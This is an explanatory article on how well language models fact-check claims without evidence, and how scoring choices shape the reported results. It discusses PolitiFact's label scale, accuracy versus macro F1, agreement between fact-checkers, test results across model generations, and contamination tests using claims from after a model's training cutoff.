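# How accurately language models fact-check claims from memory, and what retrieved evidence changes

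## What a fact-checking verdict is and how a model's verdicts are scored

Fact-checking is the practice of investigating a public claim and publishing a judgement on whether it is true. Specialist news organisations do most of this work, and their output has grown quickly since 2010. *FACTors* (Altuncu, Başkent and colleagues, 2025) compiles 118,112 English-language fact-checks that 39 organisations published between 1995 and 2025. Automated fact-checking uses software for some or all of the work, and in recent research that software is usually a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Researchers test such a model by giving it claims that professionals have already checked and counting how often its answer matches theirs. The resulting score depends heavily on choices unrelated to the model's ability, such as which labels to use, what evidence to provide and how to calculate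 the score.

### One claim and six labels

In March 2022 a post on Instagram claimed that members of the US Congress had given themselves a 21% pay raise. PolitiFact, the largest political fact-checking operation in the United States, gave the claim a verdict of "False". Curet (2022), in *Claim is false that members of Congress got a pay raise*, found that members' salaries had stood at $174,000 since 2009 and that the spending bill behind the rumour kept them frozen. The 21% increase was in the allowance that House members spend on staff, travel, rent and supplies.

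That article has the usual parts of a professional fact-check: the claim in its original wording, who made it and when, the evidence with its sources, and a verdict. PolitiFact takes its verdicts from a six-point scale, the Truth-O-Meter, which PolitiFact defines roughly like this:

| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| True | Accurate, with nothing significant missing |
| Mostly true | Accurate, but needs clarification or more information |
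| Half true | Partly accurate, but omits important details or takes things out of context |
| Mostly false | Has an element of truth, but ignores facts that would change the impression |
| False | Not accurate |
| Pants on fire | Not accurate, and ridiculous |

PolitiFact called its "Mostly false" rating "Barely true" until July 2011, when it changed the name in response to complaints that the old one put too much emphasis on "true" (Adair, 2011, *A change in the meter*). LIAR, a widely used research dataset of nearly 13,000 PolitiFact statements, still uses the old name.

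The scale mixes different kinds of judgement. "Pants on fire" differs from "False" only in how absurd the claim is, while "Mostly false" differs from "False" in whether the checker gives any credit for a small part of the claim being true. The pay-raise claim is true in one small part, because Congress did vote for a 21% increase, though not in its members' pay. Snopes, in *Did Congress ‘Give Itself a 21% Raise’ in 2022?*, reported the same facts as PolitiFact and rated the claim "Mostly False". FactCheck.org, in *Spending Bill Includes Pay Raise for Staffers, Not Members of Congress*, explained in a few sentences that the posts misrepresented the bill and didn't use a rating scale.

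*Show Me the Work* (2025), a study of what fact-checkers need from automated tools, reports that other organisations, such as Full Fact and Pagella Politica, also prefer verdicts written as sentences, and notes that a sentence can specify which part of a claim is wrong. Several fact-checkers in the study struggled to explain exactly how they get from evidence to verdict, and one spoke of "instinct".

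This makes it hard to build one answer key covering many organisations. Altuncu and colleagues mapped 68 short verdict wordings onto a common scale by hand, which covered 72,309 fact-checks. For the rest, they trained a classifier, which agreed with the hand-made mapping about 85% of the time in testing, and then corrected its least confident predictions by hand. So some of the labels treated as correct in a pooled collection like this are a model's predictions.

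### What the model gets to see

Studies compare four main conditions. In the closed-book condition, the model receives only the claim and perhaps its speaker and date. To judge the pay-raise claim, it would have to recall from training that Congress had frozen its members' pay since 2009.

A model with open web search might well find PolitiFact's own article, including the verdict, so a good score under this condition could reflect weighing evidence or just finding the published answer.

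Curated retrieval searches a prepared collection instead of the web. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) built a collection of 24,451 summaries of PolitiFact articles. For each claim, their system added the three, six or nine most similar summaries to the prompt. Every summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, so whenever the system retrieved the matching summary, the prompt contained the official answer.

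Gold evidence is the evidence that human annotators attached to a claim. Researchers give it directly to the model to test how well the model judges claims when it has the evidence a perfect search would find. For the pay-raise claim, gold evidence might be the Congressional Research Service's salary history and a summary of the bill.

In machine learning, "zero-shot" means that the prompt contains the task but no worked examples, so a zero-shot model may still be able to search. DeVerna and colleagues call a setting zero-shot when the model receives only the claim and its originator, but the search-equipped models in their study could use the web in that setting. Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, tested what they call zero-shot models both on the claim alone and with retrieved passages. The only way to tell whether a zero-shot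 score measures performance from memory is to read the study's set-up.

### The main test sets

The largest of these comes from PolitiFact's archive. DeVerna and colleagues gathered 24,611 claims from it, dating from 2007 to October 2024, and tested models on samples of about 12,300 and 6,150. They also let models answer "not enough information", but left that label out when averaging scores across labels because PolitiFact never gives it.

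LIAR-New is a smaller PolitiFact set, with 1,957 claims from autumn 2021 to mid-November 2022. Pelrine, Imouza and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Reliable Misinformation Mitigation*, chose those dates because most of GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021, which made contamination (test claims or their verdicts appearing in the training data) less likely. The pay-raise article dates from this period. Three annotators also marked whether each statement had enough context to be judged, rating 927 as possible, 581 as hard and 449 as impossible. The impossible group includes statements like "The senator said the earth is flat" that don't identify the senator. Even a careful reader couldn't settle nearly a quarter of the set from the text alone, so a model that matches PolitiFact's verdicts on those claims with only the text is guessing, picking up on the wording or remembering the case.

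AVeriTeC pairs real-world claims with evidence from the open web and labels each claim as supported, refuted, not enough information, or conflicting evidence. The version Usmanova and colleagues used has 5,783 claims and 32,818 web documents. ClimateCheck pairs 3,199 social-media claims about the climate with a collection of 394,269 scientific abstracts. It uses three labels, omitting conflicting evidence.

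AVeriTeC and ClimateCheck label how a body of evidence bears on a claim, while PolitiFact labels how true the claim is. AVeriTeC would presumably label the pay-raise claim "refuted", without anyone having to decide how much credit the office budgets deserve. A score of 60% on AVeriTeC is therefore not comparable to 60% on PolitiFact's six labels.

### Accuracy and macro F1

Accuracy is the share of claims on which the model's label matches the fact-checkers' label. It can easily be inflated when most claims have the same label. If fact-checkers found 80 of 100 claims false and 20 true, a model that answers "false" every time has an accuracy of 80%.

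Precision and recall expose the trick, because they look at one label at a time. The precision of "false" is the share of the model's "false" answers that the fact-checkers agree with. The recall of "false" is the share of the fact-checkers' false claims that the model also called false. The F1 score combines the two in a way that stays low if either is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

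The model that always answers "false" has a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 1 for that label, which gives an F1 of 0.89. Its F1 for "true" is 0 because it never gives that answer. Macro F1 is the average of the labels' F1 scores, with each label weighted equally however many claims it covers. Here it is (0.89 + 0) / 2, or about 0.44.

Suppose a second model judges each claim and gets 60 of the 80 false claims and 15 of the 20 true ones right. Its accuracy is 75%, five points lower than that of the model that always answers "false". Its F1 is 0.83 for "false" and 0.55 for "true", so its macro F1 is 0.69. The two measures rank the models in opposite orders. Usmanova and colleagues warn that when labels are badly unbalanced, accuracy and macro F1 can differ by as much as 20 points for the same model.

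Labels in this field are usually badly unbalanced, because fact-checkers mostly pick claims that look wrong. Lee and colleagues (2023), in *“Fact-checking” fact checkers*, found that only 11% of PolitiFact's articles and 29% of Snopes' ended in a verdict of true or mostly true. The claims that ordinary people ask about may be much more evenly split. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, studied posts on X that users had asked the platform's AI assistant, Grok, to verify in early 2026. Of the 19,042 posts that Grok judged either true or false, it judged 51.4% true. Some of those verdicts will be wrong, but if the share is roughly right, a model that tends to answer "false" would score very well on PolitiFact's archive and little better than a coin toss on the claims people ask about.

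Neither accuracy nor macro F1 gives partial credit for a verdict that is close to the correct one. If PolitiFact's label is the answer key, "mostly false" for the pay-raise claim gets no credit, just like "true", and Snopes's verdict would be marked wrong.

### What happens when six labels become two

Many studies handle near misses by merging the six labels into two. "False" and "mostly false" both become "false", so a model that answers "mostly false" to the pay-raise claim now scores a point without changing its answer.

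I don't want the effect to be left vague, so LIAR-New's own label counts can serve.

PolitiFact rated 359 of the claims "pants on fire", 1,067 "false", 237 "mostly false", 147 "half true", 99 "mostly true" and 48 "true". A model that answered "false" to every one of them would score as follows:

| Scoring | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Six labels | 55% | 0.12 |
| Two labels, "half true" on the true side | 85% | 0.46 |
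| Two labels, "half true" on the false side | 92% | 0.48 |
| Two labels, "half true" left out | 92% | 0.48 |

Merging the six labels into two categories adds at least 30 points of accuracy, and the placement of "half true" changes the result by another seven points. There is no standard placement. Splitting the labels evenly, three to a side, puts "half true" with the true claims. Markowitz, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers*, group it with the deceptive ones, and Lee and colleagues leave it out of both categories. Each choice is defensible. As *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) points out, the label is ambiguous for composite claims, which are partly true and partly false, and no two-way split can represent that mix.

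Real models also score higher with two labels than with six. DeVerna and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPT-3 reached nearly 70% accuracy on PolitiFact claims with two labels. On the six-point scale, its accuracy ranged from 10% for "true" claims to 47% for "mostly true" ones. Merging labels is still legitimate. Someone who wants to know whether Congress got a raise loses nothing when "false" and "mostly false" become one answer. But comparing one model's two-label score with another's six-label score doesn't show which model is better.

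### How far fact-checkers agree with one another

All these scores measure agreement with fact-checkers, so it matters how often fact-checkers agree with each other. Lee and colleagues matched 749 Snopes claims from 2016 to 2022 with PolitiFact claims about the same thing. The two organisations gave identical ratings to 69.6% of them. Merging "true" with "mostly true" and "false" with "mostly false" raised agreement only to 74.2%.

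The researchers then read the 228 mismatches. They attributed 98 to differences between the rating systems, since Snopes has labels such as "Miscaptioned" and "Satire" that PolitiFact lacks. In 59 cases, the checkers had focused on different aspects of the claim. The paper's example is the pay-raise claim, though it swaps the two organisations' ratings. Another 57 pairs were similar claims with different key details. In 13, Snopes had found a claim unproven where PolitiFact reached a verdict, sometimes only days later. The remaining pair was a real contradiction, over whether "anyone" in a 2014 column about voter fraud meant immigrants or all Americans.

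The human benchmark for a model is the raw 70% agreement rate rather than the one contradiction in 749, because nobody reviews a model's mismatches to excuse those that come from a difference of focus. Other pairs of fact-checkers have agreed at similar rates. Altuncu and colleagues cite a study by Lim in which PolitiFact and *The Washington Post*'s Fact Checker agreed on 49 of 77 shared claims, and one by Lelo in which Brazilian organisations agreed on 97 of 142.

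Fact-checkers disagree mostly about statements in the middle of the scale. Markowitz and colleagues compared PolitiFact's labels with the *Post*'s "Pinocchio" ratings for false and misleading statements by Donald Trump, and found a correlation of only 0.45 across 109 statements. The two nearly always agreed about "pants on fire" claims, while PolitiFact's "half true" statements received Pinocchios more or less at random. Markowitz and colleagues report near-complete agreement on whether statements were true or false. Part of their evidence is that only one of 64 statements that PolitiFact rated true or mostly true appeared in the *Post*'s database of falsehoods. That evidence is weaker than it seems, because a statement could also be missing from the database if the *Post* never checked it.

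Agreement between fact-checkers can be even lower on ordinary social-media posts. Wack and Warren describe a 2026 study by Renault and colleagues in which three hired professionals rated 188 posts and agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, about as often as the professionals agreed with one another.

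## How accurate models are when they judge claims from memory

ChatGPT's early scores, from 2023, came close to the 70% agreement between PolitiFact and Snopes. In *Leveraging ChatGPT for Efficient Fact-Checking*, Emma Hoes, Sacha Altay and Juan Bermeo gave GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model then used in the free version of ChatGPT, around 12,000 PolitiFact claims without supplying evidence. Their prompt, which *An Empirical Study of Using ChatGPT for Fact Verification Task* (2023) reproduces, asked the model to fact-check the claim, use clear words such as "true" and "false", and avoid negations.

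Later papers give slightly different figures for the result. Kuznetsova, Makhortykh and colleagues (2023), in *In Generative AI we Trust*, cite an accuracy of 68.79%, while *FACT-GPT* (2024) lists the preprint under another title that gives the score as 72%. Either way, accuracy with two labels was roughly seven in ten.

Kuznetsova and colleagues also tested ChatGPT and Microsoft's Bing Chat on true, false and borderline statements about five topics, including COVID-19, the Holocaust and Russia's war against Ukraine. ChatGPT judged 72% of the statements correctly and Bing Chat 67%.

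*News Verifiers Showdown* (Caramancion, 2023) tested four chatbots on the same 100 fact-checked news items, asking them to label each one true, false or partially true. Caramancion used only items from September 2021 or earlier, so that the GPT models' training data could cover them. GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, got 71 right. Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing AI got 64 each, and GPT-3.5 got 62. With so few items, each score has a margin of error of about nine points, so GPT-4's lead could be due to chance. Only Bard and Bing AI could search the web, so their scores may not reflect memory alone.

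PolitiFact tested ChatGPT on 40 of its own fact-checks, and ChatGPT gave the same rating half of the time (Abels, 2023, *Can ChatGPT fact-check?*).

### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 3,000 PolitiFact claims

*The perils and promises of fact-checking with large language models* (Quelle and Bovet, 2024) is the most informative of these early tests because it reports accuracy for every label, on two scales, with and without web search. Quelle and Bovet drew 500 claims for each of the six labels from 21,152 PolitiFact fact-checks published between 2007 and 2022. The equal numbers remove the usual advantage of always answering "false".

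When judging from memory, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 saw only the claim, its author and its date. With search, they also wrote a Google query and read ten results, each with a title, a link and a short extract. They could then answer or search again, for up to three rounds. Quelle and Bovet also tried adding the most relevant passages from the full web pages, but this didn't help.

The researchers removed PolitiFact's pages from the search results but apparently left in articles by other fact-checkers, so a search for the congressional pay-raise rumour could still have returned Snopes's verdict. The scores with search may therefore be a little too high.

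With the six labels merged into two, and "half true" on the true side, the models put this share of claims on the correct side:

| PolitiFact's label | GPT-3.5, memory | GPT-3.5, search | GPT-4, memory | GPT-4, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pants on fire | 92% | 93% | 92% | 94% |
| False | 82% | 89% | 88% | 86% |
| Mostly false | 80% | 71% | 69% | 56% |
| Half true | 36% | 52% | 52% | 67% |
| Mostly true | 42% | 67% | 79% | 81% |
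| True | 49% | 68% | 71% | 85% |
| Unweighted mean | 64% | 73% | 75% | 78% |

When only PolitiFact's exact label counts as correct, the scores fall by more than half:

| PolitiFact's label | GPT-3.5, memory | GPT-3.5, search | GPT-4, memory | GPT-4, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pants on fire | 26% | 0% | 29% | 12% |
| False | 64% | 86% | 47% | 56% |
| Mostly false | 9% | 11% | 50% | 41% |
| Half true | 3% | 0% | 12% | 4% |
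| Mostly true | 9% | 37% | 60% | 61% |
| True | 37% | 34% | 22% | 33% |
| Unweighted mean | 25% | 28% | 37% | 34% |

From memory, GPT-4 was right about 75% of the time on a two-label scale and about 37% of the time on a six-label scale, better than the 50% and 17% expected from random guessing. Its main weakness was in matching PolitiFact's judgements of how true or false a claim was. It rated 92% of "pants on fire" claims as false but labelled only 29% of them "pants on fire".

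GPT-4 working from memory is least accurate on "half true" claims on both scales. Its 52% accuracy on the two-label scale is about what random guessing would achieve. This is to be expected because "half true" is right next to the line between the two categories, so an error of one step is enough to cross it. One of Quelle and Bovet's examples shows the same problem from the other side of the line, with a claim that the Obama administration had paid a ransom to Iran. The model found reports of a payment, couldn't confirm what it was for, and answered "half true". PolitiFact had rated the claim "mostly false", so the model's answer counts as wrong on both scales, even though it was a reasonable near miss.

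Search helped GPT-4 less than the two-label mean suggests. Its accuracy rose by about ten points on average for the three labels on the true side but fell by about four on the false side, where "mostly false" dropped from 69% to 56%. Its mean accuracy on exact labels also fell. GPT-3.5 gained more, nearly ten points with two labels, though with search it matched none of the "pants on fire" or "half true" ratings.

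Quelle and Bovet also cite accuracies "above 80 and 89%" for unambiguous verdicts with search in their conclusion. Those numbers match the means for only the two ends of the scale, "pants on fire" and "true". GPT-4 scored 82% on that pair from memory, so the 89% with search should be compared with 82%, not 75%.

Quelle and Bovet let the models answer "uncertain" but don't explain how they counted those answers. If they had included all 500 claims per label, every percentage would be a multiple of 0.2, and most of the published ones aren't. They seem to have left some claims out, most likely the ones the model called uncertain. That would make the models look more accurate than they would in a study that counts "uncertain" as a wrong answer.

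### The lean towards "false"

Working from memory, GPT-3.5 was right about at least 80% of the claims under each label on the false side, but fewer than half of those on the true side. It did well on false claims partly because it called most claims false.

Quelle and Bovet report that GPT-3.5 called 58.2% of the claims false, compared with 22.89% for GPT-4. These figures probably count only the label "false". The two-label results imply that GPT-3.5 put about 71% of all claims on the false side and GPT-4 about 58%. The correct share was half, so both models leaned toward false, GPT-4 much less than GPT-3.5.

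Both models also judged many true claims to be false. GPT-3.5 put 51% of the claims that PolitiFact had rated "true" on the false side, and 58% of the "mostly true" ones. For GPT-4 the shares were 29% and 21%. About four in ten of GPT-3.5's "false" verdicts were for claims from the true half of the scale, as were a little under three in ten of GPT-4's. A "true" verdict from either model was more reliable than a "false" one.

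A model can also fail to confirm a true claim without calling it false. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023), ChatGPT judged 20 true political headlines. It called three true and four false, and did not commit to either verdict on the other 13.

Quelle and Bovet suggest that models lean toward "false" because it is harder to establish that a statement is entirely true than to spot a falsehood. PolitiFact rates a claim "true" only if nothing significant is missing, while a single contradicting fact can be enough to rule that rating out. A model with patchy memory will often fail to confirm every part of a true statement, and may then judge it false. If this is right, evidence should reduce the lean, and it did. With search, the share of claims that GPT-3.5 put on the false side fell from 71% to about 61%, and GPT-4's share fell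 from 58% to almost exactly half.

The model may instead be judging claims by who made them. Quelle and Bovet's prompts named the author of each claim, and on PolitiFact the author is often a strong clue to the verdict. *A Revisit of Fake News Dataset with Augmented Fact-checking by ChatGPT* (2023) counts 1,082 claims there with "Viral image" as their source, of which the journalists judged 1,035 false. Of Barack Obama's 595 statements, 53% counted as true, compared with 21% of Donald Trump's 967. A model that had learned only that viral images are usually false could label them all false and be right 96% of the time. Nobody has shown that GPT-3.5 worked like this, but judging by source and knowing the facts would produce similar scores on false claims from social media, so a good score there is weak evidence of knowledge.

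In that same paper, ChatGPT rated statements as more credible than PolitiFact's journalists had, by 38 to 41% for Democratic politicians, 24 to 47% for Republican ones and 21 to 39% for social-media accounts. This seems at first to contradict the lean.

Much of the conflict could come from the mix of true and false claims in each set. When nearly every claim is false, almost every mistake a model can make is to call a false claim true. In LIAR-New, 85% of claims are on the false side. If GPT-3.5 were as accurate on each label there as it was in Quelle and Bovet's experiment, it would call about 80% of the claims false. Because 80% is less than 85%, the model would look too trusting, even though it called 71% of a balanced set false. To measure a model's lean properly, one has to look at its errors on true and false claims separately.

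### Why the headline scores disagree

Later studies report numbers very different from 75%. When DeVerna and colleagues tested standard models from memory on PolitiFact's six labels, the models had macro F1 scores of roughly 0.1 to 0.3. GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, scored 0.26. The difference does not necessarily mean that the models got worse or that the earlier result was wrong.

Most of the difference in accuracy comes from the label scale. GPT-4 scored 75% on one scale and 37% on another when judging the same claims, so the change of scale alone accounts for 38 points.

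The gap between GPT-4's 37% and GPT-4o's 0.26 remains. The unweighted mean of a model's accuracy over the labels is its macro recall, and GPT-4o's macro recall was 0.25, so on the same measure GPT-4o scored about 12 points below GPT-4. Some of that may be a real difference between the models, and some could come from the set-up. The prompts differed. DeVerna and colleagues also scored every model on all 6,137 claims, so "not enough information" counted as a miss, whereas Quelle and Bovet seem to have dropped their "uncertain" answers. The published numbers are not enough to separate these causes.

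The smallest model in DeVerna and colleagues' study, Meta's Llama 3.2 3B, had the lowest score, 0.14. It caught 78% of the "mostly false" claims, but only 17% of its "mostly false" answers were right, which means it gave that answer to roughly seven claims in ten. If labels were merged, such a model would score fairly well on any test set made up mostly of false claims.

Class balance has little effect on the comparison between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If GPT-4's exact-label accuracies held for the mix of labels in DeVerna and colleagues' sample, its overall accuracy would be 39% instead of 37%. With two labels the mix matters much more. The next table applies the accuracies that Quelle and Bovet measured from memory to three different mixes of claims:

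| Mix of claims | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Always answering "false" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers for each label | 64% | 75% | 50% |
| PolitiFact's archive, as DeVerna and colleagues sampled it | 67% | 77% | 60% |
| LIAR-New | 77% | 83% | 85% |

The models are the same in every row. GPT-3.5 scores 13 points higher in the last row than in the first because LIAR-New has so many false claims, on which GPT-3.5 was strong. Even so, it goes from well ahead of the fixed answer to behind it.

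The middle row also helps explain why Hoes, Altay and Bermeo report 69% accuracy for GPT-3.5 and Quelle and Bovet report 64%. If the 12,000 claims in the earlier study, by Hoes, Altay and Bermeo, had about the same mix as the whole archive, Quelle and Bovet's results would predict 67%, which is close enough to treat the two results as the same finding. The results differ much more on exact labels. In the earlier study the model matched 10% of "true" claims and 47% of "mostly true" ones, while Quelle and Bovet found 37% and 9%. A model's choice between two neighbouring labels seems to depend on the details of the test.

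How a score is reported can cause just as much confusion. In March 2026, HealthDay's *AI gets a D when judging scientific medical claims* reported that ChatGPT had scored 60% when judging whether research had supported more than 700 hypotheses from scientific papers. Ammon News' *Study finds ChatGPT gets science wrong more often than you think*, about the same research, gives an accuracy of 76.5% in 2024 and 80% in 2025.

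Both numbers can be correct. Guessing between two answers scores 50%, and 80% is 60% of the way from there to a perfect score:

(80 − 50) / (100 − 50) = 0.6

Even after this correction, the result probably overstates how well ChatGPT judged the hypotheses. It recognised only 16.4% of the false ones, so here it leaned heavily towards answering "true". If the 16.4% and the 80% accuracy come from the same round of testing, at most 24% of the hypotheses can have been false, because otherwise the errors on false ones alone would have pulled the accuracy below 80%. Answering "true" every time would then have scored at least 76%.

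Models' judgements of these hypotheses, which aren't fact-checked claims, show that language models don't always lean towards "false". A hypothesis from a research paper looks plausible and authoritative, while a claim from PolitiFact's archive often looks like a rumour. Models may respond partly to that difference in tone, in which case the direction of their errors would depend on the kind of claim they're given.

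### Closed-book scores in 2025 and 2026

Newer models judging claims from memory have scored anywhere from below the most basic baseline to about 80%, on quite different tests:

| Model | Claims | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | PolitiFact, six labels | 27% | 0.26 |
| o1 | PolitiFact, six labels | 42% | 0.38 |
| GPT-4o | AVeriTeC, four labels | 53% | – |
| Llama 3.1 70B | AVeriTeC, four labels | 64% | 0.43 |
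| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63 claims from AVeriTeC | 81% | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.1 | JSFactCheckBench, three labels | – | 0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | JSFactCheckBench, three labels | – | 0.60 |

GPT-4o's two accuracy figures are less impressive when compared with always giving the most common label. In DeVerna and colleagues' sample, that label is "False", and always choosing it would give 31% accuracy. On AVeriTeC, always answering "refuted" would give 61%, which is higher than the 53.2% that *ClaimCheck* (Putta, Devasier and Li, 2025) lists for GPT-4o without evidence.

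Usmanova and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the words in AVeriTeC's claims. It had no evidence and no knowledge of the world beyond its labelled examples, and it reached 55.2%. A model can evidently score in the fifties on this test by recognising wording typical of refuted claims.

The o1 row shows results for an early reasoning model, which OpenAI released in 2024. Reasoning models work through a problem in many intermediate steps before they answer. DeVerna and colleagues compared four of them with standard models from the same companies. On macro F1, o1 beat GPT-4o by 0.12, DeepSeek-R1 beat DeepSeek-V3 by 0.06, and o3-mini beat GPT-4o by 0.01, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scored 0.03 below the standard Gemini 2.0 Flash. DeVerna and colleagues report a typical gain of 0.06, which is the average for the three that improved. The average across all four is about 0.04.

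Reasoning helped a little, but not every time, which is roughly what one would expect if the main problem is missing facts. Extra steps can expose a contradiction or an arithmetic mistake, but they can't produce the salary of a member of Congress if the model never learned it. The o1 result is the strongest evidence for a larger benefit, although o1 and GPT-4o may differ in more than their reasoning. All of these models date from early 2025 or before, and none of the 2026 results in the table compares the same model with reasoning on and off.

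In Usmanova and colleagues' test on AVeriTeC, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 did far better than the older models, with 81.0% accuracy and a macro F1 of 0.69. The test used 63 claims, so the model's accuracy on a larger set could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 89%. Even 70% is well above GPT-4o's score and above the 61% for always answering "refuted". Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from 2024, had 64.0% accuracy but a macro F1 of only 0.43, a sign that it did badly on the rarer labels. The gap between accuracy and macro F1 was considerably smaller for Opus 4.8, so its higher accuracy doesn't come just from choosing the most common label more often.

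The lower scores for GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 come from a very different test, described in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked language models 85 questions about misleading information that had circulated on Japanese social media, and split the answers into 1,913 claims. Three professional annotators then checked each claim against government sites, news organisations and other approved sources. The models under test classified the 1,738 claims that had a usable label as "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information".

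When given only the claim, Sonnet 5 scored a macro F1 of 0.600 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.549. Four smaller Japanese models scored between 0.444 and 0.490, and random guessing scored 0.313.

Some of the shortfall comes from the labels rather than from gaps in the models' knowledge. The annotators marked 559 of the 1,738 claims "not enough information" based on a set of at most ten web pages per claim. A model working from memory doesn't have those pages, so it may correctly judge a claim true and still be marked wrong because the annotators couldn't confirm it. PolitiFact's labels don't have this problem, since its reporters keep researching a claim until they can rate it or drop it.

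Niwa and colleagues also varied how much context the models saw with each claim. Adding the date on which the evidence was collected hardly affected GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 5, and neither did adding the original question and the full answer that the claim came from. With the full answer included, the four smaller models called nearly every claim supported, and their scores fell to between 0.256 and 0.327, about the level of guessing. One of them, LLM-jp-4, went from 54% "supported" verdicts to 93%, even with the deciding passage of evidence in the prompt. A confident paragraph around a claim seems to have made these models more likely to call it supported.

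The table does not show that Opus 4.8 has more factual knowledge than Sonnet 5 or GPT-5.1, because the languages, labels and sources of the claims all differ. AVeriTeC's claims also come from published fact-checks, which a model may have read in training, while no fact-checker had published a verdict on the claims that Niwa and colleagues used.

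## Knowing a fact versus remembering the published verdict

A model given no evidence can correctly call the congressional pay-raise claim false for three reasons. It may have learned that members' salaries have been $174,000 since 2009. It may have retained the verdict of PolitiFact's article from its training data. Or it may have no relevant information and rely on how the claim sounds, since shocking numbers about politicians in Instagram posts are usually wrong.

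Each of these earns the same point on a test, but they are not equally useful for checking a claim that started spreading this morning. Knowing the salary history still helps if the new claim depends on it. Remembering a verdict helps only if somebody has already checked the same claim. Judging a claim by how it sounds works as long as new falsehoods resemble old ones, but it fails on true stories that sound odd.

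### The contamination argument

Researchers mostly worry about the remembered verdict. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Published fact-checks are part of the text that models train on.
2. Models can recall the verdicts in those fact-checks.
3. Nobody has published a verdict on a new claim, so a model's score on old claims overstates how well it would do on new ones.

Models have almost certainly read fact-checks. Quelle and Bovet point out that the GPT models' training data includes Common Crawl, an archive of web pages going back to 2008. OpenAI keeps the full data private, so outsiders can't check whether it includes a particular article. There is indirect evidence in *Hypothetical Documents or Knowledge Leakage?* (2025), in which seven models wrote passages about the claims in three fact-verification tests. The passages often contained sentences that the tests' gold evidence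 supported. The models had probably read the sources behind the tests, but this doesn't show that they had read the verdicts.

The evidence that models can recall verdicts is weaker. A model that remembered PolitiFact's ratings should be able to reproduce them, but GPT-4o's macro F1 on the six labels was only 0.26 from memory. It reached 0.90 when DeVerna and colleagues put nine article summaries with their verdicts in the prompt. A model might still remember that somebody debunked a rumour but not whether the label was "False" or "Pants on fire", which would raise its two-label score but barely affect its six-label score.

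To test whether a model is remembering published verdicts, researchers compare its accuracy on claims from before and after its knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. But news reports from after the cutoff are missing from the training data too, so a drop in accuracy could mean either that the model has no verdicts to remember or that it doesn't know what happened.

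### GPT-4 on claims from after its cutoff

Pelrine and colleagues built LIAR-New for this kind of test. They excluded its 27 claims from September 2021, the month of GPT-4's cutoff, from their experiments. OpenAI had said only that "the vast majority" of the model's data ended that month, so the data may include a small amount of later material.

GPT-4 saw only the statement, with no speaker or date. In one version it answered 0 for false or 1 for true. In another it gave a score from 0 to 100, which the researchers split at 50. For comparison they used RoBERTa, a much smaller language model from 2019, which they had trained on the older LIAR statements and their labels. The table gives accuracy and then macro F1:

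| Could a reader judge the claim from its text? | GPT-4, 0 or 1 | GPT-4, 0 to 100 | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible | 91%, 0.74 | 83%, 0.62 | 79%, 0.57 |
| Hard | 74%, 0.69 | 65%, 0.61 | 64%, 0.61 |
| Impossible | 71%, 0.59 | 56%, 0.50 | 84%, 0.72 |
| All claims | 81%, 0.69 | 71%, 0.61 | 76%, 0.64 |

GPT-4 distinguished true claims from false ones even though it can't have been trained on most of the verdicts. If "half true" counts as true, its macro F1 was 0.69, compared with 0.46 for always answering "false". Its 81% accuracy is not impressive in itself, because always answering "false" would get 85% of these claims right.

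It is harder to say whether GPT-4 did worse on LIAR-New than on older claims. The same prompt gave 66.5% accuracy on LIAR, but the labels there are much more evenly balanced. A better comparison uses the accuracies that Quelle and Bovet measured for each label, mostly on claims from before the cutoff. With those accuracies and LIAR-New's mix of labels, GPT-4 would be expected to get 83% right, and it got 81%. Its accuracy and macro F1 imply that it was right about roughly 60% of the claims on the true side and 85% of those on the false side, compared with an expected 64% and 86%.

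Gaps this small could easily come from differences in the prompts, since Quelle and Bovet also told the model who had made each claim and when. The model version matters more. When Pelrine and colleagues ran the 0-or-1 prompt on LIAR with a later release of GPT-4, accuracy fell from 66.5% to 56.0%.

### Why earlier tests found little or no drop

Quelle and Bovet plotted accuracy by the date of the claim and found no sudden drop after September 2021 for GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. If anything, accuracy was higher for more recent claims, with and without search. They suggest that the models learned about later events through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model is trained to produce answers they prefer.

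That could account for a few well-known events. But to keep the average up, the raters would have had to teach the models about a wide range of political claims, and nobody outside OpenAI can check whether they did. More ordinary explanations are also possible.

The test wasn't very sensitive. The data ended in 2022, and the main curve was a yearly rolling average, which would make a sudden fall look gradual. The 3,000 claims covered about 15 years, or about 200 a year if evenly spread, so a three-month average would use only about 50 claims and have a standard error of around six points.

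Quelle and Bovet sampled equal numbers of each label overall, but not within each year, so the most recent claims were probably also false more often than the older ones. If their labels were as skewed as LIAR-New's, that alone would raise GPT-3.5's accuracy by 13 points and GPT-4's by eight, enough to hide a real decline.

The same problem can make performance seem to decline when it hasn't. *Evaluating open-source Large Language Models for automated fact-checking* (Fontana, Corso and colleagues, 2025) tested four open models from Meta and Mistral on 50 claims a year from 2013 to 2023, half of them true, and on 500 claims from 2024. On the 2024 claims, the F1 score for true claims fell and the score for false claims rose. But only 30 of the 2024 claims were true. A model that correctly labels 70% of true claims and 70% of false ones, whatever their date, would have an F1 of 0.70 for both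 labels on the balanced years. On the 2024 sample, it would score 0.22 for "true" and 0.81 for "false", because the false claims it wrongly accepts would far outnumber the true claims it correctly accepts. The pattern in the paper would therefore be expected even if the cutoff made no difference.

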